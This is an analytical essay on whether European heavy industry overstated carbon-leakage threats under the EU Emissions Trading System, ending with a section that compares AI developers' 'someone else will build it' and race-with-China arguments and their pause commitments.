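Even a perfect measure of relocation risk would not tell a government whom to pay. Some firms will leave with or without free allowances and others will stay either way, so allowances given to either group prevent no leakage. Martin and colleagues argue that a government should give each allowance to the firm where it does most to reduce the expected loss:

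expected loss = probability of relocating × jobs or emissions lost if the firm relocates

The best allocation is reached when one more allowance would reduce the expected loss by the same amount at every firm that receives any.

To apply the rule, the researchers also asked managers how their answers would change if the firm received free allowances for 80% of its emissions. They converted scores of 1 to 5 into relocation probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10%, 55% and 99%. Suppose two firms are the same size, and one scores 5 with or without free allowances, so its probability of relocating stays at 99%. The other scores 3 without them and 1 with them, so its probability falls from 10% to 1%. Under the rule, the government should give the allowances to the second firm, although the first is far more likely to leave.

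The researchers then compared the EU's rules for 2013–2020 with the best way of distributing the same number of free allowances:

| | EU rules | Best distribution among firms | Best distribution among sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk | 6.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Emissions at risk | 22.8% | 13.2% | 21.9% |

They also calculated how few free allowances the EU could have given out without increasing the risk of relocation. Under the EU's rules, free allowances covered 52.3% of emissions. Covering 1.6% would have kept the risk to jobs the same, and covering 13% would have kept the risk to emissions the same. Because of sampling error, the true figures could be as high as 7% and 22%, but both are less than half of what the EU gave away.

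The emissions at risk are the share of emissions at firms that might relocate, which is different from a leakage rate. The researchers assumed that all of a relocating firm's emissions would move with it. Their conversion from scores to probabilities is also rough, since it treats a firm whose manager expects to cut production by 10% as having a 10% chance of leaving altogether. The exact percentages are less reliable than the general result that most of the free allowances barely affected the decisions of the firms that received them.

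A government would also struggle to follow the rule exactly, because it cannot observe how a firm would respond to free allowances. If it based allocations on interviews, managers would soon learn which answers bring more allowances. The researchers tried a simple formula based only on each firm's workforce and emissions, and found that it still reduced both risks substantially. Choosing better sectors would have reduced the emissions risk much less, as the last column of the table shows, because firms within a sector differ so much.

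### Windfall profits

Some firms probably made money from the carbon market, partly by selling allowances they did not need. Between 2013 and 2020, a plant kept its full free allocation unless its output fell by at least half. A plant that received 100,000 allowances based on its output before the 2008 financial crisis and then cut production and emissions by 40% could sell 40,000 of them.

Firms could also charge customers for allowances they had received free. Suppose a plant emits one tonne of CO2 per tonne of product, receives 90% of its allowances free and buys the rest at €20. Its carbon bill is €2 per tonne of product. If it raises its price by €12 and keeps its customers, it gains €10 on every tonne.

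Investors seem to have noticed that companies were gaining from their allowances. Martin and colleagues cite a study by Bushnell, Chong and Mansur, which found that when the carbon price collapsed in April 2006, share prices of companies in the ETS fell, particularly in industries that used a lot of carbon or electricity. If allowances had mainly been a cost to these companies, their share prices should have risen.

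The best-known estimate of the total comes from Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group that wants a stricter ETS. It puts industry's windfall profits for 2008–2019 at up to €50 billion, which is the top of a range rather than a central estimate. The figure is based on work by the consultancy CE Delft, which added the value of surplus allowances, the savings from using cheaper international carbon credits, and the revenue from passing on the cost of free allowances. The last part is the largest and the least certain, because estimates of cost pass-through vary widely.

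A firm that made a windfall from higher prices could probably have paid for at least some of its allowances, but it might still have relocated without free ones.

### A shorter list and a border charge

The EU changed the test for 2021–2030. It now multiplies a sector's trade intensity by its emissions intensity, measured in kilograms of CO2 per euro of value added, and lists the sector if the result is above 0.2. Sectors between 0.15 and 0.2 can still qualify after a closer look at their profit margins, markets and scope for cutting emissions. The formula contains no carbon price, so the €30 assumption no longer affects which sectors are listed, and a sector can't qualify on trade intensity alone.

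The new list has 63 sectors, less than half as many as the old one, but the European Commission says they produce about 94% of industrial emissions in the ETS. The threshold is fairly low. A sector with a trade intensity of 30% qualifies if it emits more than 0.67 kg per euro, which would be a carbon cost of 2% at the old €30 price. The old test for moderate carbon intensity required 5%.

A place on the list has become more valuable. Listed sectors can receive 100% of the benchmark amount for free, while others get 30% until 2026 and then less each year until 2030. At the carbon price of €79.11 that S&P Global reported on 17 July 2026, being on the list is worth about €5.5 million a year to the plant in the earlier example. That is half of what the plant would have gained in eight years at €30.

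For some sectors, the EU is replacing free allowances with a border charge, the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). Importers of goods such as steel and cement pay according to the CO2 emitted in making them. If foreign steel carries the same carbon cost as European steel, a European steelmaker can pay for its allowances without losing EU customers to imports. The charge does not help it sell steel outside the EU, where its rivals may still pay nothing for carbon.

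The EU began phasing in the charge at the start of 2026 and planned to end free allocation in the covered sectors by 2034. Industry and some governments then pressed for more time.

### The 2026 review

In March 2026, ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, wrote to the Commission calling the ETS an "existential risk" for key industries, according to Dwyer's *Q&A* (2026), published by the climate news site Carbon Brief. Italy had already asked the EU to suspend the system, and some steel and chemical companies complained about its cost. Spain, the Netherlands and five other countries urged the Commission not to weaken it.

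The first concessions concerned benchmarks, which the Commission was updating for 2026–2030. The update reduced free allowances for some plants. The Commission said it had "listened carefully" to industry's concerns and would propose separate benchmarks for particular sectors (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation*). Makuch (2026) reports in *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions* that member states approved the update in June, after the Commission promised more free allowances in the coming review.

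The Commission published its proposals on 17 July. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) lists several things that industry had wanted:

- Sectors covered by the border charge would keep some free allowances until 2038 instead of 2034.
- Other sectors at risk of leakage would remain eligible for up to 100% of the benchmark amount until 2038.
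- Industry would receive extra free allowances worth €6 billion between 2026 and 2030.
- The cap would fall by 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% a year from 2036, compared with 4.4% before.

In return, companies would have to invest the full value of their free allowances in cutting emissions in the EU. Dwyer reports that from 2031 they would get 80% of the allowances for submitting an investment plan and the other 20% only after showing results. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, complained that the conditions could add bureaucracy. A company that already planned to invest that much would have to do little extra to meet them.

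ICAP describes another condition, under which companies that move operations out of the EU would have to return allowances. This would make it more expensive to collect free allowances for years and then leave. But it wouldn't discourage companies from warning that they might move when they don't intend to, because companies that stay keep their allowances.

Industry gained even more in the negotiations that followed. In November, governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on a reserve of about 121 million free allowances for energy-intensive sectors, as The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026) reports. The Commission had proposed about 88 million. At July's carbon price, 121 million allowances would be worth roughly €9.6 billion. A few days later, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon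 market reform is softened* (2026) described a leaked compromise on the main reform with further concessions on free allowances.

Negotiators also reached a provisional deal on 1 December to strengthen the border charge, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). A stronger charge on imports would weaken the case for free allowances in the sectors it covers, but the EU was moving towards keeping both for longer. The Parliament's environment committee backed significantly more free allowances than the Commission had proposed, according to *Reaction* (2026), a statement by the climate campaign coalition CAN Europe.

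However, CAN Europe points to six European steelmakers, together investing more than €10 billion in low-emission steel, that asked the EU not to depress the carbon price artificially. A high price hurts their dirtier competitors more, so they have less reason to warn about leakage and may even have reason to play it down.

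## Whether firms overstated the threat

Firms clearly stood to gain by overstating the risk that they would relocate, but that doesn't show that they did. There is good evidence that they exaggerated some of what they said, but nobody can check their most alarming warnings, because those were about a policy the EU never adopted. Even where firms exaggerated, governments may not have believed them, or may have had their own reasons to hand out free allowances.

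### What a regulator learns from a warning

A cement company has a fair idea whether it would close a plant if it had to pay for its allowances, but the ministry that regulates it does not. Economists call the company's knowledge private information.

Suppose a ministry regulates two plants of the same size. The owner of the mobile plant would move production abroad if it didn't get free allowances. The owner of the immobile plant would complain, but would pay for allowances and stay. Free allowances are worth €5 million to either owner. The ministry wants to give them only to the mobile plant but can't tell which one it is.

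If the ministry helps any plant whose owner threatens to leave, both owners will write to say they may leave, including the one who is bluffing, because a letter costs nothing and may bring in €5 million. Before the letters arrived, the ministry thought each plant had a 50% chance of being the mobile one, and receiving both gives it no reason to change that estimate.

A threat is informative only if it costs more to make when it is false, but firms pay no penalty for making false threats when they lobby. If the ministry could catch one false threat in four and fine the owner €24 million, a false threat would cost €6 million on average, and the owner of the immobile plant would not make one.

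Firms can also try to look needy through their actions. Harstad and Eskeland (2010), in *Trading for the Future*, model a permit market in which the government later gives more permits to firms that appear to need them. Firms anticipate this and buy permits to signal their need.

For example, suppose a permit to emit one tonne costs €30 and a firm can cut its emissions for €25 a tonne. Normally it would make the cut and save €5 a tonne. But if the government treats permit purchases as a sign of high costs, the firm may buy 1,000 permits instead, spending €5,000 more than it would on cuts. If this earns it 500 extra free permits in the next round, worth €15,000, it comes out €10,000 ahead. When many firms do the same, the permit price rises above the cost of cutting another tonne, and the market no longer directs the cuts to the firms that can make them most cheaply.

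Harstad and Eskeland found that if pollution is very harmful and the government intervenes often, these distortions outweigh the gains from trade, so non-tradable permits would work better. An earlier version, *Trading for the Future* (2007), has the problem going away if the government can commit not to intervene. The EU has rewritten its allocation rules for each new phase of the ETS, so European firms had good reason to expect more intervention.

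The model is theoretical, and the EU's formula rewards past output, not permit purchases. The nearest real case involves cement plants, which kept their full free allocation unless output fell by at least half. *Economic under-determination* (Ehrenstein and Neyland, 2021) describes how economists noticed that plants in countries with a construction slump seemed to be producing just above that threshold. Some of the excess clinker, the intermediate product ground into cement, was exported as far as South America. In Spain, the share of clinker in cement rose from 76% in 2008 to 80% in 2013, although a higher share means more emissions per tonne of cement.

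Luta and Lytton (2016), in *The EU Emissions Trading Scheme so far*, made a similar accusation for the campaign group Sandbag. Cembureau, the European cement association, replied that claims of overproduction were "based on thin air." But an executive at a cement multinational told Ehrenstein and Neyland that the company did use the rule to maximise its free allowances. Exploiting a threshold is different from signalling need, but it shows that some cement makers changed what they produced to get more allowances, which takes much more effort than writing an alarming letter.

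### The cement warnings of 2008

In 2008 the EU was deciding how many of industry's allowances to auction from 2013. Cembureau commissioned a study from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which concluded that leakage would seriously affect EU cement production, according to CPI Worldwide's *Carbon leakage*. Ehrenstein and Neyland quote BCG's estimate that at a carbon price of €25 a tonne, more than 80% of European production would be "at risk of offshoring".

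National associations issued similar warnings. CemNet's *UK cement firms in CO2 pricing fears* (2008) reports BCG's findings for Britain, and CPI Worldwide's *Cement industry faces extinction if CO2 certificates are auctioned off* describes a study by the consultancy McKinsey for two German associations. The British Cement Association gave its own estimate to a House of Lords committee in June. KHL's *Cembureau concerns over carbon trading plans* (2008) reports the starkest prediction, which Cembureau's chief executive made in December, shortly before the European Parliament voted.

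| Source of the warning | Policy assumed | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| BCG, for the EU | €25 a tonne | More than 80% of cement production at risk of moving |
| BCG, for the UK | More than £28 a tonne, with allowances bought | The entire industry threatened |
| McKinsey, for Germany | Full auctioning by 2020 | Imports replace at least half of clinker production |
| British Cement Association | 20% auctioned in 2013, rising to 100% by 2020 | Costs of €2.4 billion over eight years, including electricity, and probably more imports |
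| Cembureau | €35 a tonne, full auctioning in 2020 | All integrated clinker and cement production lost, with 40,000 direct jobs |

Companies then quoted the consultants. HeidelbergCement cited BCG and McKinsey when it said the scheme could cost it an extra €920 million a year in the worst case. It also discussed what it would do if "forced to close the German plants" (Construction Briefing's *Heidelberg attacks EU carbon trading plans* (2008)).

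The warnings had some basis. Making a tonne of cement typically emits about 0.6 tonnes of CO2, so a carbon price of €35 would add about €21 to its cost. The cement executive whom Ehrenstein and Neyland interviewed some years later said that cement sold for €60 to €70 a tonne, and that shipping a tonne from China to Rotterdam cost €7. On those figures, plants near ports had good reason to worry. But cement is expensive to move by road, and most plants sell within about 200 km. For all EU production to disappear, importers would have had to undercut inland plants too, even after paying for transport from the port. Even in Ponssard and Walker's model, inland regions were initially protected.

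BCG's phrase "at risk" also made its forecast hard to refute, because the forecast would not have been wrong even if only 10% of production had left.

Later events did not test any of these forecasts, because cement went on the carbon leakage list, plants got most of their allowances free, and carbon stayed cheap for years. When the price reached about €80, more than twice the level at which Cembureau had predicted extinction, the industry still received free allowances. Global Cement reports that Cembureau has since calculated that a price of €90 could represent 12–15% of an average plant's production costs. Buying every allowance at €90 would cost about €54 per tonne of cement, so the newer figure presumably covers only the allowances that plants have to buy, which may be why it sounds far milder than Cembureau's 2008 warning.

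When firms win an exemption by warning about a policy, no one can check the warning, because the exemption spares them the conditions they warned about. Cement production figures would look much the same whether the exemption saved cement makers that were honest or rewarded ones that had exaggerated.

Looking only at plant closures could also have led to the wrong conclusion. CemNet reported in the same article that Cemex, Castle Cement and Lafarge had all cut production and jobs in Britain in the previous few months. The recession caused these cuts, which came years before the proposed auctions were due to begin.

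### Steelmakers' claims that could be checked

The most direct accusation of exaggeration concerns steel. In *To what extent are EU steel companies susceptible to competitive loss*, Okereke and McDaniels (2012) examined the three largest steelmakers in the EU at the time, ArcelorMittal, Corus and ThyssenKrupp. They used interviews, case studies and public data to assess two arguments the industry made for special treatment: that steelmakers had few ways left to cut emissions, and that they could not pass on their costs. They found both partial and weak, and concluded that the firms had strategically exaggerated their vulnerability.

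They attribute the strategy's success to the politics of EU climate regulation and to information that the firms had and regulators lacked. Much of the analysis behind steel's reputation for vulnerability relied on estimates, often from the firms themselves, of what cutting emissions would cost.

Okereke and McDaniels's qualitative assessment is good evidence that the firms' public case was weaker than they made it sound. But it doesn't estimate how much production would have left if steelmakers had paid for their allowances. It also doesn't show that the firms were insincere, since people can sincerely believe weak arguments.

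The firms had some grounds for saying they could not cut emissions as much as the ETS required. Steel Times International reports that the European Commission's own research centre thought the industry could cut its emissions by at most 11–19% by 2030, compared with an ETS target of 37.4%. The article calls the target impossible for steel companies to meet. However, steelmakers can buy allowances instead of making the whole cut themselves, so the finding shows only that compliance would be expensive. The industry was also less pessimistic in its research than in its lobbying. *Steel Industry* (2013) says steel companies showed a "Janus face" because they were sceptical in debates about the ETS while they developed low-carbon technology through a long-running programme called ULCOS.

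The evidence on cost pass-through is less favourable to the industry. Sandbag's *The Carbon Leakage Conundrum* cites a 2015 study for the Commission which found that companies in sectors meeting the EU's leakage criteria had nevertheless passed on carbon costs. The study covered six sectors, including steel and cement. On the industry side, Cembureau said a PwC study made it clear that cement makers could not pass on the costs (CemNet), and a NERA report for the steel association Eurofer argued that steelmakers would probably lose market share if they passed on much of the cost. The dispute is hard to resolve with data from those years because allowances were too cheap to cause the large price rises that would have tested how customers react.

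Eurofer went further and said that EU climate policy was already "forcing the shift of industrial production" to other parts of the world, according to AIST's *EUROFER Says Industry Competitiveness at Risk from EU Energy, Climate Policy*. This claim can be checked against the record because it was about the present rather than future auctions. Ehrenstein and Neyland describe a 2013 study in which consultants, at the Commission's request, looked for leakage between 2005 and 2012 and found none. The consultants attributed changes in steel trade mainly to European demand and the growth of Chinese production. Branger, Quirion and Chevallier also found no effect of the carbon price on net imports of steel in those years.

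The consultants could not rule out that free allowances had prevented leakage, which is a reasonable defence of steelmakers who warned about what would happen without them. But the industry does seem to have overstated the threat when it said that climate policy was already driving production away, at least if it meant the ETS.

Cembureau made a similar leap in 2014, when the Commission kept cement on the leakage list. It said that the risk of leakage had increased since 2009 because of the economic crisis and rising energy costs (CemNet's *EU ETS* (2014)). Carbon had become much cheaper over that period. A recession may make any extra cost harder for a weak company to bear, but production lost because of the recession itself is not carbon leakage.

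Information from industry may also have affected how many allowances steelmakers received. The EU usually set benchmarks from the cleanest 10% of plants, but it lacked the data on waste gases to do this for steel, so it relied partly on technical reference documents after consulting the industry. *Pervasive EUAs free allocation* (Sanin and Sourisseau, 2019) calculated that the result was equivalent to 1.616 allowances per tonne of crude steel, compared with 0.841 under the usual rule. The gap may be partly an accounting effect. Many steelworks send waste gases to nearby power plants, which the paper had to leave out for lack of data, so some of the cleanest sites in its sample may have low figures because some of their emissions occur at the power plants.

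### The steelmakers who disagreed in 2026

In June 2026, ArcelorMittal, thyssenkrupp Steel and voestalpine issued a new warning that the ETS would raise the cost of making steel in the EU by around 50% by the early 2030s (thyssenkrupp Steel, 2026). Together they produce about 60% of Europe's integrated steel, which is made from iron ore rather than scrap. They said that without reform, steel-intensive manufacturing could shrink by 30–40%, putting up to 5 million jobs at risk, and they asked for a pause in ETS cost increases.

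The warning did not include the assumed carbon price, and its figure of 5 million jobs includes those at companies that use steel, so nobody could turn it into a leakage rate.

Less than two weeks later, the six steelmakers that CAN Europe cites said nearly the opposite. In Outokumpu's *Joint statement by European steel leaders* (2026), they wrote that the pressure on competitiveness came mainly from expensive electricity, gaps in infrastructure and global overcapacity, "not from carbon pricing". They still asked for a stronger border charge to protect against leakage. These companies would gain from a high carbon price, so their statement isn't neutral either. But it would be odd for a group of European steelmakers to ask the EU to keep carbon costs high if those costs were about to destroy European steelmaking as a whole.

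Carbon Market Watch's *The deep divide in the steel lobby shown through numbers* (2026) traces the split to investment decisions. Since 2020, the three companies that asked for a pause have relined blast furnaces with a combined capacity of about 26 million tonnes a year. Relining replaces a furnace's heat-resistant bricks and can keep it running for another 15 to 20 years. ArcelorMittal has relined nine of its 11 EU furnaces in the past five years, for an estimated €0.8–1.2 billion.

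Relining a furnace costs far more than issuing a press release, so it is better evidence of what a company expects. A steelmaker that planned to leave Europe soon would be unlikely to spend that much on furnaces that could run into the 2040s. However, the companies may have relined because they expected governments to keep protecting them. Carbon Market Watch calls relining a bet against the ETS. If so, the investments show that the companies expected to stay under a softened policy, but not that they would stay if they had to pay in full for their emissions.

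The firms have benefited from that bet so far. According to ICAP, the Commission's proposals a month later included restoring 15% of the phased-out free allocation from 2028 for sectors covered by the border charge. If the proposal becomes law, nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without the restored allocation.

### Regulators overestimate costs too

Forecasters often overestimate what regulation will cost, even when they have no reason to exaggerate. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later assessments for more than two dozen rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The forecasts, which came mainly from regulators, overestimated total costs much more often than they underestimated them.

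One reason was that the rules often achieved less than planned. If a regulator expects 100 plants to spend €1 million each and only 70 comply, the total cost is €70 million instead of €100 million, even though the estimate for each plant was right. Harrington and colleagues found that regulators' estimates of the cost per unit of pollution cut were about as likely to be too low as too high.

Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, were the exception. Forecasters consistently overestimated their unit costs, partly because firms found cheaper ways to cut pollution than forecasters had expected. The EU ETS is a policy of this kind, so an honest forecaster in 2008 might well have overestimated its cost to industry. Regulators get some of their cost data from industry, but they usually have little reason to make their own rules look expensive. A cost warning that proves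 too high is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty on its own.

### Effects on policy and forecasts

The warnings probably affected policy, most clearly in the reform for 2021–2030, because by then lawmakers had the early studies that found no leakage. According to Ehrenstein and Neyland, even industry lobbyists tended to accept that none had occurred so far.

A draft from the European Parliament's environment committee would have sorted sectors into several levels of risk and given fewer free allowances to the less exposed ones. In February 2017 the full Parliament voted to keep a single threshold instead. A campaigner told Ehrenstein and Neyland that the steel lobby sent a letter five days before the vote and formed an alliance with trade unions in the German state of Saarland. This is an opponent's account, and nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the letter.

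According to Sandbag, industry associations lobbied together during the same reform for every listed sector to receive 100% of its benchmark. Shortly before the vote, a few sectors broke away and persuaded the Parliament to exempt them from the correction factor that scales down everyone's allocation. Sandbag expected steel, oil refining, fertilisers and aluminium to be among those exempted, which would have meant deeper cuts for the other sectors. All the sectors had claimed to need full protection while the allowances came out of governments' auction revenue, but some argued that they needed it more than others once they had to compete with each other for allowances.

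Governments would probably have given out some free allowances even without exaggeration from firms. Ehrenstein and Neyland suggest that the generous allocations before 2013 were partly a political move to get businesses to accept the system. A minister who fears losing a steelworks may also prefer to overprotect it, since voters would notice its closure more than lost auction revenue.

There is much less evidence that the warnings distorted academic forecasts. Around 2008, economists at British, French and German institutions published leakage rates for key sectors under different allocation rules. One of them told Ehrenstein and Neyland that the rates were not meant as predictions, but industry associations saw that high rates would help their lobbying. In that case, the models influenced the lobbyists. Firms could have influenced models by supplying inflated cost estimates, as Okereke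 and McDaniels suggest for steel, but differences in policy and market assumptions already explain most of the gap between academic forecasts and later findings.

### Can anyone settle the question?

Ehrenstein and Neyland argue that the threat of leakage "can neither be established, nor dismissed", because leakage is always a forecast, so its absence so far proves little, and because politicians can never be sure an economy is competitive enough. They think the uncertainty is real, so they don't accuse industry of simply manufacturing doubt, as some companies have done over climate science.

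The leakage claim became harder to test when it shifted from trade to investment. After researchers failed to find leakage in trade, the employers' federation BusinessEurope publicised a survey in which most executives expected carbon prices to rise and to reduce their investment in Europe. Nobody can check these expectations against trade data, and the executives knew that lawmakers were about to revise the rules.

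Firms had some grounds for warning about investment leakage. It was the only kind of leakage with a statistically significant pooled effect in Chen and colleagues' review. Sato and Burke, who are not allied with the steel lobby, wrote that carbon costs had so far been very low for steelmakers using blast furnaces, but that uncertainty about future allowance prices did discourage new investment in Europe. In 2008 the British Cement Association told the House of Lords that one of its members had put €1 billion of EU investment on hold because of uncertainty about the ETS. Putting off a profitable investment costs a company money, which makes it more credible than a threat, though delaying a cement plant in 2008 may not have cost much.

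Firms also know their own plants better than their critics do. An outsider who sees healthy profits may not know that a kiln needs replacing or that a large customer is about to switch supplier. But some insiders agree with the critics. Bruno Vanderborght, a former senior cement executive, co-wrote a report on the sector and said that large emissions cuts were possible "without driving the industry abroad", given the right policies (World Cement).

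Campaigners also have reasons to exaggerate, since a large windfall attracts more attention than a small one. Carbon Market Watch says the three steelmakers that asked for a pause received free allowances worth about €25 billion between 2021 and 2025. That figure covers all their free allowances, and they presumably had to surrender most of them to cover their own emissions. Carbon Market Watch also says ArcelorMittal's free allowances in 2024 equalled 111% of its emissions, so about a tenth of them were surplus. Sandbag (2026) argued in July that the ETS was a net benefit to European steelmakers, and Thyssenkrupp objected.

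Ehrenstein and Neyland are right about the general threat, but governments can still test narrower claims. They can check whether production is already leaving because of the carbon price, whether a company has raised its prices to cover carbon costs, and whether a plant is running only to keep its free allowances. Industry's record on such claims is fairly poor. To test the larger warnings, a government would have to ask firms to state in advance the carbon price and level of protection at which they would leave, then withdraw protection from some of them. A government that takes the warnings seriously has good reason not to do this, since those firms might leave.

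## What AI developers say about being replaced, and what they gain by it

A cement company that warned of relocation was usually asking a government for free allowances. AI developers make the replacement claim to more varied audiences. They have used it to explain why they started or joined an AI company, why they won't stop while rivals continue, and why governments should not restrict them. In 2026 several of them also asked for the whole industry to slow down.

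### Starting or joining a company

On 25 May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, Altman wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator at the time, suggested that it launch a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces them.

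Altman had no AI company to protect from regulation when he wrote privately to Musk, a wealthy potential backer, and he promised to "aggressively support all regulation". But he was proposing to start an AI project, and Musk was more likely to help if he believed that nobody could prevent AI anyway. Altman would lose little if that claim was wrong.

The claim that others will build AI does not by itself justify building it. If others would build exactly the same thing, a founder achieves no more by building it than by abstaining. The founder also has to believe that the others would do it worse, which is why Altman mentioned Google.

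Anthropic makes the same two-part argument. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls developing a potentially dangerous technology "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. The bet makes sense only if powerful AI really is coming regardless.

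*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a fuller version of this argument. The idea behind Anthropic was that the total risk from AI could be lower with a careful company than without it, because other developers would adopt its published safety methods and copy its practices to compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

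Suppose Anthropic's example leads other developers to remove 20 units of risk they would otherwise have created, while its own models and the extra competition add 10. The world is then 10 units safer than it would be without Anthropic. If they add 30 instead, the world is 10 units worse off. Anthropic's founding argument therefore depends on two replacement rates that nobody has measured. The rate for capabilities has to be high, so that the company speeds up AI development very little, and the rate for caution has to be low, so that nobody else would have set the same example.

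Critics say Anthropic used to make a more modest case. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. It later released models it described as being at the frontier. A company in the lead has to argue that others would have reached the same point almost as soon, whereas one that stays behind hardly needs a replacement claim because it speeds up the field very little.

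Carlsmith sees the replacement claim as the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, but warns that people can misuse it when they simply want to be involved. Carlsmith had written about the dangers of AI for years before joining Anthropic in November 2025, and thinks that a wiser world would not currently allow any company, including Anthropic, to develop superintelligence. Someone trying to promote a new employer would be unlikely to say this. Still, Carlsmith planned to accept shares in the company, at least for the time being, and the replacement claim makes it easier to take such a job with a clear conscience.

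### Carrying on while rivals do

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that depends much more on what its competitors do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.

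Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still current on 2 December. In it, the company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. That would be a replacement rate above 100%, measured in risk. Anthropic loosened its commitment on the basis of this forecast, adding that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

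An appendix sets out when competitors' behaviour would oblige Anthropic to delay. The two strongest commitments cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers or double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
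- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.

Whether Anthropic must delay depends heavily on the standard of proof. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 70% chance that no competitor is close behind. That is probably not "clear evidence", so it has no obligation to delay, even though a delay would probably not let anyone overtake it. If the policy instead required clear evidence that a competitor *was* close before Anthropic could go ahead, it would have to wait given the same 70% estimate. The second commitment is also easy to escape, because one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it.

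But these commitments are a minimum, and Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the commitments apply.

Anthropic's exception for competitors predates 2026. The staff member who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions of the policy had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The staff member also accepts that many people thought Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

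In the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. A careless rival could therefore influence OpenAI's standards, although the conditions limit how far OpenAI could lower them.

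The audience for these policies includes staff, customers and legislators. GovAI notes that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them. A developer that persuades these people that pausing alone is useless can keep training and releasing models on schedule. If the developer is wrong, it takes risks a pause would have avoided, and most of the harm would fall on other people. The company's reputation does suffer somewhat, as PC Gamer's headline shows.

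### Arguing against rules

AI developers argue most like cement companies when they oppose regulation. California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. In August 2024 OpenAI warned the state senator behind the bill that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to protect developers' ability to train on copyrighted material, and warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China.

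The industry's lobbyists made similar arguments for a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the head of a trade organisation who called the ban "important in the race against China". Another lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand.

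These warnings are easy to make, and developers get lighter rules if the warnings work. But many of the politicians who heard them already agreed. The White House had titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had warned that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind everywhere. It is therefore hard to say how much the lobbying changed. The same is true of lobbying over carbon leakage, because ministers had their own reasons to protect steelworks.

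Anthropic's position on regulation is more mixed. It has supported some safety laws, but in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked bill drafted by the company "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. If that is right, a company can ask for regulation and still end up with lighter rules overall.

### Would it matter if China came first?

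The warning about China combines the claim that Chinese developers would build whatever American developers did not with the claim that the United States would suffer lasting harm by coming second. Arbel and Tokson mostly dispute the second claim, arguing that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals copy advances quickly, and that customers can easily switch between models.

Their main example is OpenAI's o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and said little about its methods. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, but Arbel and Tokson say those leads depend on factories and practical know-how that are much harder to copy.

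The o1 case supports the idea that a rival can match a leader quickly, which makes a lead less valuable. But DeepSeek might have taken longer if o1 had not shown that the approach worked.

A common objection is that a lead could become permanent once AI systems improve themselves. Arbel and Tokson replied in May 2026 that technological progress usually meets diminishing returns, that chips and electricity would still limit it, and that a rival would catch up after its own systems began to improve themselves. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

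If progress doubles in speed, a rival six months behind lacks what used to be a year's worth of progress. Arbel and Tokson could be right that the rival will still catch up in six months, but the leader has a much larger advantage until then. Whether that matters depends on what someone could do with the advantage. Vice President JD Vance has warned that an American pause could leave people "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but answer that deploying superintelligence before anyone can reliably control it would be extraordinarily reckless, whoever came first.

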